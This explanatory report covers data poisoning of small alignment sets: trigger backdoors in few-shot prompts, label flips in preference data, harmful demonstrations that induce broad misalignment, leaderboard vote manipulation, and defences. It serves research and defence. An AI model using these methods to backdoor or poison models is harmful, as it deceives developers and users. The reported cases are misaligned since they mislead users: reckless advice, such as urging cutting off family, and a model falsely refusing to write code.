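# Poisoning the small example sets that specify a model's values

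## How a few examples can set what a model values

A large language model first learns to continue text from an enormous body of writing. This training leaves it able to give both good and bad answers, and developers then have to specify which ones they want. They can write some of this down as rules, but tone, tact and caution are hard to capture that way, so they convey much of what they want by example. A model's "values" here are its dispositions to give some answers rather than others or, if its job is grading, to score some answers above others. An adversary who tampers with the examples can change those dispositions. One bad example may have little effect in a set of a hundred thousand, but some sets now in use have fewer than ten.

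A developer can give a model examples in three ways. The first is to put a few demonstrations in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. Each demonstration pairs an input with the response the model should give. The model infers what to do from this few-shot prompt, but its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) don't change. The second way is to fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which means training it further so that its weights change and the effect lasts beyond the conversation. The third is to collect preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one.

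Large developers combine these routes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. Hired labelers first wrote demonstrations of the behavior the company wanted. They then compared the model's outputs, and OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons to predict which output people would prefer.

### From comparisons to a score

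A reward model gives each answer a number, but annotators supply only verdicts of better and worse. The Bradley–Terry model connects the two:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it.

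Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, by minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights, $D$ for the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ for the answer marked better, $y_l$ for the answer marked worse, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the set.

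A label flip swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$, and under this loss one flipped pair can offset many honest ones. Each pair pulls on the scores with a force proportional to $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_l) - r_\phi(x,y_w))$, the probability the model currently gives to the opposite label. Suppose the better answer already leads by 3. An honest pair then pulls with a force of about 0.05 and a flipped copy with about 0.95, so one flipped label balances about twenty honest ones on the same two answers. This is how the loss normally works, since it makes the largest corrections where the model's prediction is furthest from the label.

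Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to score well:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The language model has weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it answers $x$ with $y$. In this formula $D$ supplies only the prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on demonstrations. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers differ from the reference model's, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this difference. Developers commonly optimize this objective with an algorithm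 called PPO. Any error in $r_\phi$ is also an error in the objective, and only the penalty limits its effect.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result, that the best possible solution $\pi^*$ to the RLHF problem has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

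with $Z(x)$ a factor that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry difference, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

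where $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ takes the place of the reward model's score. It is positive when the model has become more likely than the reference model to give answer $y$, and negative when it has become less likely.

Each training step raises the probability of the answer marked better and lowers that of the answer marked worse. Again, the change is largest where the model's current ranking conflicts with the label. A poisoned pair therefore changes the language model directly rather than through a reward model.

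### Sets of ten or fewer

Researchers use "small" for example sets of very different sizes. *GEM* (2025), a method for aligning models in specialist fields, describes 3,000 preference pairs as few-shot, compared with 30,000 to more than 100,000 in a typical RLHF project. Personalization relies on far fewer, because the user has to read and compare answers to produce each label. *PerSPL* (2026) observes that a reward model must learn a new user's tastes from a handful of comparisons, and *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a separate model trained on so few will overfit, learning incidental features of those examples along with the user's tastes.

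DITTO, an early method for sets of this size, aims to fit a model to one person's way of writing from fewer than ten demonstrations (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024, *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*). It assumes that anything the person wrote is better than anything the model produces. Training starts with a short fine-tuning run on the demonstrations. The model then generates several answers to each demonstration's prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer the demonstration to each answer. Generation and DPO training then repeat with the improved model. Older answers stay in the pool and rank below newer ones. In each training batch, 70% of pairs compare a demonstration with current output, 20% compare a demonstration with earlier output, and 10% compare the model's newer answers with its older ones.

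A single demonstration can be the preferred answer in forty different comparisons if the model generates ten answers per demonstration in each of four rounds. Both numbers are within the range that Shaikh and colleagues tried.

The evaluation used seven training texts from each of 20 authors, half of whom wrote emails and blog posts and half news. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like the author. Because GPT-4 tends to favor machine-like prose, the researchers also ran a blind study in which 16 people each supplied four demonstration emails and then chose between outputs. The table gives each method's win rate against the other methods, in percent.

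| Method | Emails and blogs | News | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO on Mistral 7B | 71.7 | 82.5 | 68.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations | 56.8 | 73.9 | 55.5 |
| Few-shot prompt, GPT-4 | 63.9 | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| Few-shot prompt, Mistral 7B | 46.9 | 40.4 | not tested |
| GPT-4 with no examples | 31.9 | 19.4 | 27.3 |

Most of the gain came from the first few demonstrations. Going from one to three raised the win rate by about 12% relative to its starting level, and going to seven raised the total gain to only about 15%. In another trial, one person wrote four demonstrations and labelled 500 preference pairs. Training on the 500 pairs did not match DITTO with the four demonstrations, even when the paired answers came from a model already fine-tuned on those demonstrations. This result rests on one person's data, and Shaikh and colleagues call it preliminary. The study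 also concerns only style, which is a limited kind of value, and uses only one trainable model. Still, training on seven short texts changed that model enough to cause side effects. It often refused to write programs, claiming not to know how.

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) extend the idea to explicit rewards. They derive a reward from demonstrations alone by training a small classifier that uses a short list of features to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own answers.

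A few examples can also define a grader. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied tasks with no checkable answer, where expert judgment is scarce. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert. A copy of the weaker model graded the outputs, and reinforcement learning trained the writer to get higher grades. Ye and Benton measured the resulting improvement as a percentage of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores.

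Graders that had five of the expert's graded examples in their prompt were "largely ineffective", in Ye and Benton's words, because the writer soon learned to raise the grader's score without raising the expert's. A rubric did better. The expert model wrote it after seeing ten outputs with the expert's and the grader's assessments of them, and it recovered up to 35% of the improvement on stories, compared with 8% for a grader with a plain prompt. On experiment plans the rubric also recovered about 35%, but the plain prompt alone recovered 39%, so the ten examples didn't help. Graders fine-tuned on 3,000 graded outputs, with 1,500 more in each round, recovered around 80% on stories and all of the improvement on plans.

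The method also used far more expert data than the figure of ten suggests. To find a good rubric for stories, Ye and Benton generated 20 candidates, checked them against 800 expert-graded stories and kept the best three. Including later checks, the run used about 3,000 expert assessments.

Neither Shaikh and colleagues nor Ye and Benton tested poisoning, so their results show only how much honest examples can do. The two designs would probably differ in how well they resist poisoning. DITTO assumes every demonstration is better than every generated answer, and it has no step that would catch a bad demonstration. A rubric spoiled by a bad example would be checked against hundreds of other expert grades, which could reveal the problem if those grades were clean.

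A third experiment comes closer to tampering. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave small reward models a user's past preference pairs, then reversed the labels on those pairs without changing the text. When the pairs were in the prompt, only 14% of the model's initially correct predictions changed. When the researchers instead used the pairs to update some of the model's weights, with a method of their own, 78% changed. The prompted models were not much safer in practice, since they predicted the user's choices with only 51% to 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The weight-updating method reached 61% to 75%. If a set of examples steers a model well, anyone who can alter the set can also steer the model. The method's update is a sum with one term per pair, and reversing a label reverses the sign of that term. If five pairs all push the same way with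 equal force, flipping one removes two fifths of the total push, whereas flipping one of 5,000 such pairs removes 0.04%.

### What an attacker may change, and to what end

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a standard vocabulary for these attacks. Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. A tampered demonstration in a prompt falls outside that definition because no training takes place, but this report includes it because it serves the same purpose as a tampered training example. A poisoned example is one that an adversary has added, altered or relabelled to change what the model learns. The dose is the number of poisoned examples, and the share is the dose divided by the size of the whole set. One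 poisoned demonstration among five is a share of 20%, while the same dose among GEM's 3,000 pairs is a share of 0.03%. The two measures need separate names because the dose can matter more than the share, as *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) points out.

What attackers can do depends on where they stand in the process.

| Power | What the attacker chooses | What the attacker cannot change | Who might have it |
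|---|---|---|---|
| Flip labels | Which answer counts as better | The prompt and both answers | A hired annotator |
| Insert or replace examples | Prompt, answers and label | The rest of the set | A contributor to a shared dataset, or a writer of demonstrations |
| Edit text | The wording of an example | Its label | Someone whose material other people label |
| Rate answers | The prompt and the rating | The answer, which the model writes | Any user of a chatbot that learns from feedback |

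Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider an annotator who flips labels the most realistic threat to preference data, since annotators only judge finished answers. Fine-tuning on demonstrations is more vulnerable because the people who supply the examples write the responses themselves. An attacker who can only rate answers as a user has the least control, because they must get the model to produce the unwanted answer before they can reward it. Some attackers can read the whole dataset or the model's weights, while others see only the finished product's outputs.

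An attacker may want a general shift, so that the model leans a certain way on every input or on every question about some subject. Or the attacker may want a backdoor, which is behavior that appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger, such as a rare phrase. Researchers usually measure both by the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the behavior the attacker wants appears. A backdoor is harder to carry out, because the attacker must plant the trigger in the examples and also get it into a later input. It is also harder to find, because a developer who tests the model on ordinary inputs sees ordinary answers. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance usually shows up in routine accuracy figures. A general shift in values may not, because a model can favor one side of a contested question and still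 get its arithmetic right.

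## Poisoned examples in a few-shot prompt

A few-shot prompt is among the smallest example sets in use, and it may be the easiest to tamper with. An attacker needs only a way to change a few lines of text that precede each query, without access to the model's weights or training data. In many products the user never sees those lines. For example, a company that runs a spam filter may write a dozen demonstrations once and place them before every message its customers submit.

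*Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of product, where the attacker builds the prompt and users can only send queries. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds the same trigger to a few demonstrations that already have the label the attacker wants. All the labels remain correct, so checking them doesn't reveal the attack. But the trigger appears beside only one label, and a model that infers its task from the demonstrations can pick up this regularity along with the real one. When a later query contains the trigger, the model tends to give the attacker's label regardless of the rest of the query.

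The main experiments used three classification tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, whether a post is offensive, and which of four topics a news story belongs to. Each prompt held about 10 to 12 demonstrations, of which four to six (roughly a third to 60%) were poisoned. The 15 models, released between 2021 and 2023, ranged from 1.3 billion to 180 billion weights.

On film reviews, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on average across five sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was 91.7% with the poisoned prompt and 91.3% with a clean one. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on offensive posts for all five models, and 91% to 99% of the time on news. With clean demonstrations, the same trigger in a film review produced the attacker's label only 1% to 3% of the time in the three smallest models, so the poisoned demonstrations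 caused the effect, not the trigger's wording.

In a second version, the trigger is the phrasing that introduces each label. The attacker also controls that phrasing for the user's query, so they can set off the backdoor even when the query contains nothing unusual. This version succeeded 96% of the time on film reviews. Zhao and colleagues also reached 93% on GPT-4 in a summarizing task, but they added biased instructions and changed the answers in the demonstrations, so the result is little evidence of how well poisoning works when the labels are correct.

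### Two other attackers

An earlier paper, *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), also studied few-shot prompts, but the attacker was a dishonest model provider. The provider fine-tunes the backdoor into the weights, and an honest user then writes a clean prompt with four demonstrations. This is difficult for the attacker because the backdoor has to work with whatever prompt the user writes. On film reviews, it worked on 48% of inputs in a model with 1.3 billion weights, 99% at 2.7 billion and 100% at 6 billion. The attack needs computing power and can damage the model's other abilities. After the film review backdoor was added to the largest model, its German-to-English translation score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 28.5 to 11.8.

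*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker with much less control. The attacker can alter part of a pool from which someone else draws demonstrations at random, but doesn't know the model, the queries or the layout of the prompt. They change at most five words, characters or tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads) in each example, leave the labels alone, and try to lower accuracy in general. With the whole pool altered and five demonstrations per prompt, Llama2-7B's accuracy on film reviews fell from 89% to between 19% and 27%, depending on the type of edit. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must have reversed many answers or given answers that weren't labels.

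Random labels did far less harm in the same experiment, lowering Llama2-7B's accuracy from 89% to 82% and GPT-4's from 95% to 93%. Similarly, reversing the labels in a prompt changed few predictions in the reward-model experiment by Wang, Zhao and colleagues. A model that can already recognize a bad review doesn't depend heavily on the labels, so an attacker who only flips them may gain little. But random labels did more harm when the distinctions were less familiar, lowering Llama2-7B's accuracy from 73% to 44% on a task with four emotions.

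### The weight of one example in a short prompt

In a prompt of four demonstrations, each one supplies a quarter of the evidence about what the developer wants. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, offer a mathematical account of how that evidence adds up. They treat the model as weighing two explanations of the prompt, the honest task $\theta_1$ and the attacker's rule $\theta_2$. By Bayes' theorem, each demonstration multiplies the odds between the two:

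$$\frac{P(\theta_1\mid S)}{P(\theta_2\mid S)} \;\propto\; \frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)}\cdot\left(\frac{P(y_t\mid \hat{x},\theta_1)}{P(y_t\mid \hat{x},\theta_2)}\right)^{m}\cdot\left(\frac{P(y\mid x,\theta_1)}{P(y\mid x,\theta_2)}\right)^{n}$$

Here $S$ is a prompt with $m$ poisoned and $n$ clean demonstrations. The input $\hat{x}$ contains the trigger, and $y_t$ is the attacker's label. The input $x$ is clean, and $y$ is its correct label. Under Ren and colleagues' assumptions, if the odds on the left equal $R$, the attack succeeds with probability at most $1/(1+R)$.

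Some invented numbers show why a short prompt is fragile. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, a poisoned demonstration is 20 times as likely under the attacker's rule as under the honest task, and a clean one is twice as likely under the honest task. With three clean demonstrations and one poisoned, $R$ is $2^3/20 = 0.4$, and the limit on the attack's success is 71%. Adding four clean demonstrations raises $R$ to 6.4 and lowers the limit to 14%.

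The figure for clean demonstrations probably overstates how much they help the defender. A well-made backdoor gives correct answers on ordinary inputs, so a clean demonstration is almost equally likely under both explanations and its factor is close to 1. The limit then stays near 95% no matter how many clean demonstrations surround the poisoned one. To count against the attacker's rule, an example would have to show the trigger with a different label.

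The account also does not fully explain attacks that use correct labels. It works well for poisoned demonstrations with wrong labels, which the honest task cannot explain. In Zhao and colleagues' prompts the labels were correct, so the honest task explains them as well as the attacker's rule does, and the poisoned factor should also be close to 1. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests. The models must have responded to something outside the formula, perhaps the repeated pairing of the trigger with the label.

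There is little direct evidence on how much an attacker can do with only one or two poisoned demonstrations. When Zhao and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples in tests on film reviews, the attack's success rate rose steeply with each added example and stayed above 90% once there were more than four. The version that uses phrasing as its trigger began above 80% and approached 100% as poisoned examples were added.

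He and colleagues' pool allows a rough estimate of the effect of one altered example when the goal is instead to lower accuracy. Altering 10% of the pool lowered accuracy on film reviews by more than 7 percentage points. A prompt of five examples drawn at random from this pool has a 41% chance of including at least one altered example ($1-0.9^5$), and four fifths of those affected prompts include exactly one. If the other prompts kept their normal accuracy, accuracy on the affected ones fell by about 17 points on average. One altered example in five therefore appears to lower accuracy substantially, though much less than altering all five, which lowered it by 62 to 70 points.

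The trigger's position matters a great deal. When Zhao and colleagues moved the trigger to other places within the demonstrations and the query, average success across the five OPT models fell from 94% to below 20%. This kind of backdoor can therefore be brittle, and an attacker who can't control how the final query looks may have trouble setting it off. The test varied where the trigger appears inside each text, which is separate from where the poisoned demonstrations appear in the list.

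Larger models are not reliably safer. The attack's success rate on film reviews was 85% for OPT with 30 billion weights, 98% for OPT with 66 billion, and 87% for Falcon with 180 billion. In Kandpal and colleagues' tests, the largest model was usually the easiest to backdoor, although on news topics the success rate was only 59% for that model and 90% for the middle one. GPT-4 resisted He and colleagues' edits much better than the small models did, losing 9 to 14 points on film reviews. However, He and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's internals and had to prepare the edits on Llama2-7B, so GPT-4's size may not explain its resistance.

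### From labels to conduct

All of these attacks make a model misclassify things, or in one case write a bad summary. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering whether poisoned demonstrations can also change how a model treats people. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model that picks up one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. The prompts contained eight pieces of reckless advice, either all about money or all about extreme sports. In one condition, each piece appeared as the assistant's answer to a user's question, and the prompt ended with an open slot for the next answer. In the other, the same text appeared as excerpts from third-party documents for the model to consult.

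The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten separate sets of eight answers for each subject, and 64 test questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored every response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. With the financial advice, 30.6% of responses were misaligned when the advice appeared as demonstrations, compared with 0.6% when it appeared as documents. With the sports advice, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%.

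These failures extended well beyond the subject of the advice. On 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime, the demonstrations still produced misaligned responses 29% and 31% of the time. In one case, a user asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, and the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. Human raters who didn't know which prompt had produced each response found nearly the same gap.

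Another test on one set of financial answers helps explain the difference. The table shows the share of misaligned responses for six ways of presenting the same advice.

| Presentation of the harmful advice | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations with an open slot for the next answer | 37.5% |
| Third-party documents | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0.0% |
| Log of an assistant's past answers | 3.9% |
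| The same log, with an instruction to carry on in its style | 52.3% |
| Third-party documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

Neither the question-and-answer layout nor the harmful text had an effect by itself. The model had to treat the text as behavior to continue. When Liu and colleagues gave the same instruction with safe documents, no response was misaligned. Even a record of the assistant's own past answers had little effect unless something in the prompt suggested continuing in the same way.

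The source of the text also mattered, but only for some models. Liu and colleagues put the financial advice either in the assistant's earlier turns of a real conversation or in a software tool's output, then asked the model to continue in that manner. Gemini gave misaligned responses 52% of the time when the advice was in the assistant's turns and 45% when it was in the tool's output. The figures for Grok 4.1 were 35% and 1%.

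The demonstrations had little effect on other models. Grok gave misaligned responses to 10.9% of questions after the financial demonstrations, and Kimi K2.5 to 1.6%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none in 32 responses per condition. With so few responses, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, close to Grok's rate in a larger run, so these models may still be susceptible. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 demonstrations.

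On Gemini, just two demonstrations of reckless financial advice produced misaligned responses 41% of the time, about the same rate as with four or eight. The rate dropped to 8% with 64 demonstrations, as the model refused more often. This comparison used a single set of advice, so the decline may be partly due to the particular examples.

The main limitation for an attacker is that every demonstration in these prompts was harmful, so the experiment doesn't show how one bad example among three good ones would affect a model's behavior. The attack was also easy to notice. It had no trigger, so a developer who tried a few dozen ordinary questions would soon see reckless answers. A threshold of 30 out of 100 would have missed a subtler change of values, such as a slight lean toward one side of a dispute.

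### Defences for prompted models

The obvious remedy is to add good examples. Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed this defence for the situation that Kandpal and colleagues had studied, in which the weights contain a backdoor and the prompt is clean. In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, they fine-tuned Llama2-7B on data that was 10% poisoned, then placed five clean demonstrations per class in the prompt. On film reviews, this cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 17% for one type of trigger, but only to 60% for another. With demonstrations that also gave reasons for their labels, the rates were 10% and 53%. On a task that sorts questions into six types, the second trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 0.2%, but accuracy on clean questions dropped from 97% to 89%.

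The same remedy is much weaker when the poison is in the prompt itself. Zhao and colleagues added clean demonstrations to their poisoned prompts, and the attack's average success rate on film reviews fell only from 94% to 84%. The rate dropped to 53% in the largest of the five OPT models but stayed at 99% in the one with 6.7 billion weights. This is roughly what the Bayesian account predicts if clean examples fit the attacker's rule as well as they fit the intended task.

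To make the added examples more effective, Ren and colleagues select half for their similarity to the demonstrations already in the prompt, hoping to match some feature of the unknown trigger, and half because the model answers them correctly with high confidence. Across 11 open models and three tasks, this method beat earlier defences by 26% on average. It requires a trusted pool of clean examples, and a developer who has one could often discard the suspect demonstrations and write a new prompt from the pool.

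Examples that break the link between trigger and label should be more powerful, and Kandpal and colleagues found some evidence for this in their backdoored models. When they added the trigger to the prompt's demonstrations but kept the correct labels, the attack succeeded less often, especially in smaller models. But the defender has to know the trigger to do this. Paraphrasing the demonstrations avoids that problem for some kinds of poison. After GPT-4 paraphrased He and colleagues' altered film reviews, Llama2-7B's accuracy rose from 20% to 80% for one type of edit. It rose only from 19% to 52% for edits that swapped words for synonyms, because a paraphrase tends to preserve the synonyms' meaning.

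Liu and colleagues tested a plain warning against harmful text that arrives with an instruction to imitate it. They added a system message, a higher-priority instruction from the developer, telling Gemini to treat the text as untrusted evidence. Misaligned responses fell from between 40% and 56% to zero out of 105 in each of four tests. The attacks were fixed in advance, so a determined attacker might still find a way around the message. The message also offers little help with a developer's own few-shot prompt. Demonstrations are useful because the model continues them, so a developer who tells the model to treat them only as evidence gives up much of that benefit.

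A more ambitious approach is to train the model in advance to handle corrupted examples. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) applies this approach to a small network of the same general type as a language model. The network reads a record of its past actions and the rewards that followed, then chooses its next action without any change to its weights. In the simplest task, it picks among five slot machines with different average payouts 500 times, while an attacker falsifies some of the rewards in its record. During training, 200 attackers (one per practice task) learn to do as much damage as they can within a budget, while the network learns to identify the best machine from the falsified record.

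The researchers measured regret, the payout lost compared with always choosing the best machine. In the table, the attacker falsified 40% of the rewards and had trained against the method it faced.

| Method | Regret under attack | Regret with honest rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Network with adversarial training | 24.2 | 13.0 |
| Same network without it | 59.4 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard method | 94.3 | 8.7 |
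| Tuned method designed for corrupted rewards | 82.5 | 15.8 |

Adversarial training therefore cut the damage by more than half and did little harm to performance when the rewards were uncorrupted. But the protection depended on the type of attack. Regret rose to 88 against an attacker that adapted to the network's behavior. Training on such attackers lowered it to 37 but raised regret with uncorrupted rewards to 21.

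It is uncertain how far this would carry over to demonstrations of values. The training procedure requires the correct action for every practice task, and many questions of value have no agreed answer. The network also saw hundreds of rewards, most of them uncorrupted, so the uncorrupted ones could outweigh the rest. Sasnauskas and colleagues note that their reasoning holds only while the true average rewards can still be recovered from the corrupted record. If two of the four demonstrations in a prompt are poisoned, the other two may not be enough for any method to recover what the developer meant.

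Unlike poisoned training, a poisoned prompt loses its effect when someone removes it. But the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that traditional defences may struggle to detect an attack that never modifies the weights.

A poisoned prompt can have effects that last after it is deleted if the model's outputs are used as training data. If one of the five examples in a few-shot grader like Ye and Benton's were poisoned, any resulting bias could pass into the model trained on its grades. Similarly, a model that writes demonstrations under a poisoned prompt could produce a poisoned fine-tuning set. Deleting the prompt after training would fix the model that used it, but not the model trained on its outputs. None of the experiments described here followed a poisoned prompt through to a model trained on its outputs.

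## A handful of votes that changes a leaderboard

The Bradley–Terry formula that turns preference pairs into a reward model also ranks language models on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, one of the most popular, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then fits one score per model directly to the votes and sorts the models by score. Researchers can delete a few votes, fit the scores again and see exactly what changed. This is harder with a reward model, because its scores come from a neural network trained on the labels.

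Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, analyzed 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena on 64 models. Deleting two votes, about 0.003% of the total, put a different model in first place.

### Finding the influential votes

To find those two votes, Huang and colleagues estimate the effect of each vote separately, because there are too many combinations to try them all. MIT News (2026) points out in *Study: Platforms That Rank the Latest LLMs Can Be Unreliable* that there are more than $10^{194}$ ways to choose 57 votes out of 57,000. The researchers fit the scores once, pick two closely ranked models, and calculate how the gap between them would change if a given vote counted slightly less. They then delete the votes that do most to keep the two models in their current order and fit the scores again.

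For a single vote $n$, the estimate has roughly this form:

$$\hat\theta_{-n} - \hat\theta \;\approx\; -(y_n - p_n)\,H^{-1}x_n$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the list of fitted scores and $\hat\theta_{-n}$ is the list fitted without vote $n$. The outcome $y_n$ is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and $p_n$ is the first model's probability of winning, computed from the fitted scores. The vector $x_n$ identifies the two models compared. The matrix $H$ grows as votes accumulate, so each vote has less effect in a larger set.

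The factor $y_n - p_n$ determines how strongly a vote pulls on the scores. As in reward model training, the pull is strongest when the label contradicts the fitted scores. Both deleted Chatbot Arena votes were upsets of this kind, in which a preview version of GPT-4 lost to two much weaker open models, once on a question about packaging Python code and once on a request for C++ project ideas. Deleting the two votes made it swap places with another GPT-4 preview just above it. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare both pairs of answers, its judgment differed from the human voter's each time. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that the voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention, or not known which answer was better.

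The table shows how many deletions were enough to change the leader in each set of comparisons that Huang and colleagues tested, including two from sport.

| Comparisons | Total | Deletions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
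| WebDev Arena (web development) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis matches | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

MT-bench was the most robust of the language model leaderboards, although it has far fewer votes than Chatbot Arena. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions may explain this. But MT-bench also compares only six models, so it has about 224 expert votes per possible pairing, while Chatbot Arena, with 64 models, averages about 29. The study doesn't separate the effect of the votes' quality from the effect of their concentration on a few questions.

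The leader is also harder to displace when its nearest rival is further behind. When Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving Chatbot Arena's second-placed model, displacing the leader took 38 further deletions. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, it took 63.

Deleting votes at random had much less effect. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, in each of 100 trials. The leader kept its place in 77% of them, and in every other set of comparisons, the leader never changed. A ranking can therefore look stable under ordinary sampling noise and still depend on two particular votes. Confidence intervals gave only partial protection. When Huang and colleagues treated models as tied unless their intervals were clearly apart, 29 deletions still changed the group in first place on Chatbot Arena.

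### Deleting, flipping and adding votes

These results measure how easily deleting data changes a ranking. They do not describe an attack on a trained model, since both GPT-4 versions would have answered every prompt the same way whichever ranked first. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who was not involved in the study, told MIT News that seeing how few preferences could change a fine-tuned model might inspire more careful data collection, but the leaderboard study did not test how preferences change a model.

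An outsider would also find it harder to manipulate a leaderboard, because they usually can't delete other people's votes, and choosing the best two to delete requires the complete record. They can add votes, but they would need many more than two. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates from simulations that altering Chatbot Arena's ranking takes roughly a thousand votes. In another simulation, described in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) raised models' ranks by adding hundreds of new votes to about 1.7 million existing ones.

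*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) compares deletions with label flips, which are closer to the poisoning of preference data. On Chatbot Arena, the paper's search changed the leader with three flips or five deletions. On MT-bench, it took 46 flips or 92 deletions. The formula above explains why fewer flips are often enough. Deleting a vote removes a push of size $y_n - p_n$, whereas flipping it changes $y_n$ by 1. Between evenly matched models, $y_n - p_n$ is about one half in size, so one flip has about the same effect as two deletions. After a big upset, $y_n - p_n$ is close to 1 in size, so a flip has little more effect than a deletion.

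These counts are upper limits on the smallest number of votes needed. Both teams refitted the scores after making their changes, so the reported reversals are certain, but a different search might find a smaller set. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed five deletions on Chatbot Arena where two were enough, and 179 on WebDev Arena where Huang and colleagues had found a set of 18. The method can also miss votes that have little effect individually but a large effect together.

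### What one label is worth

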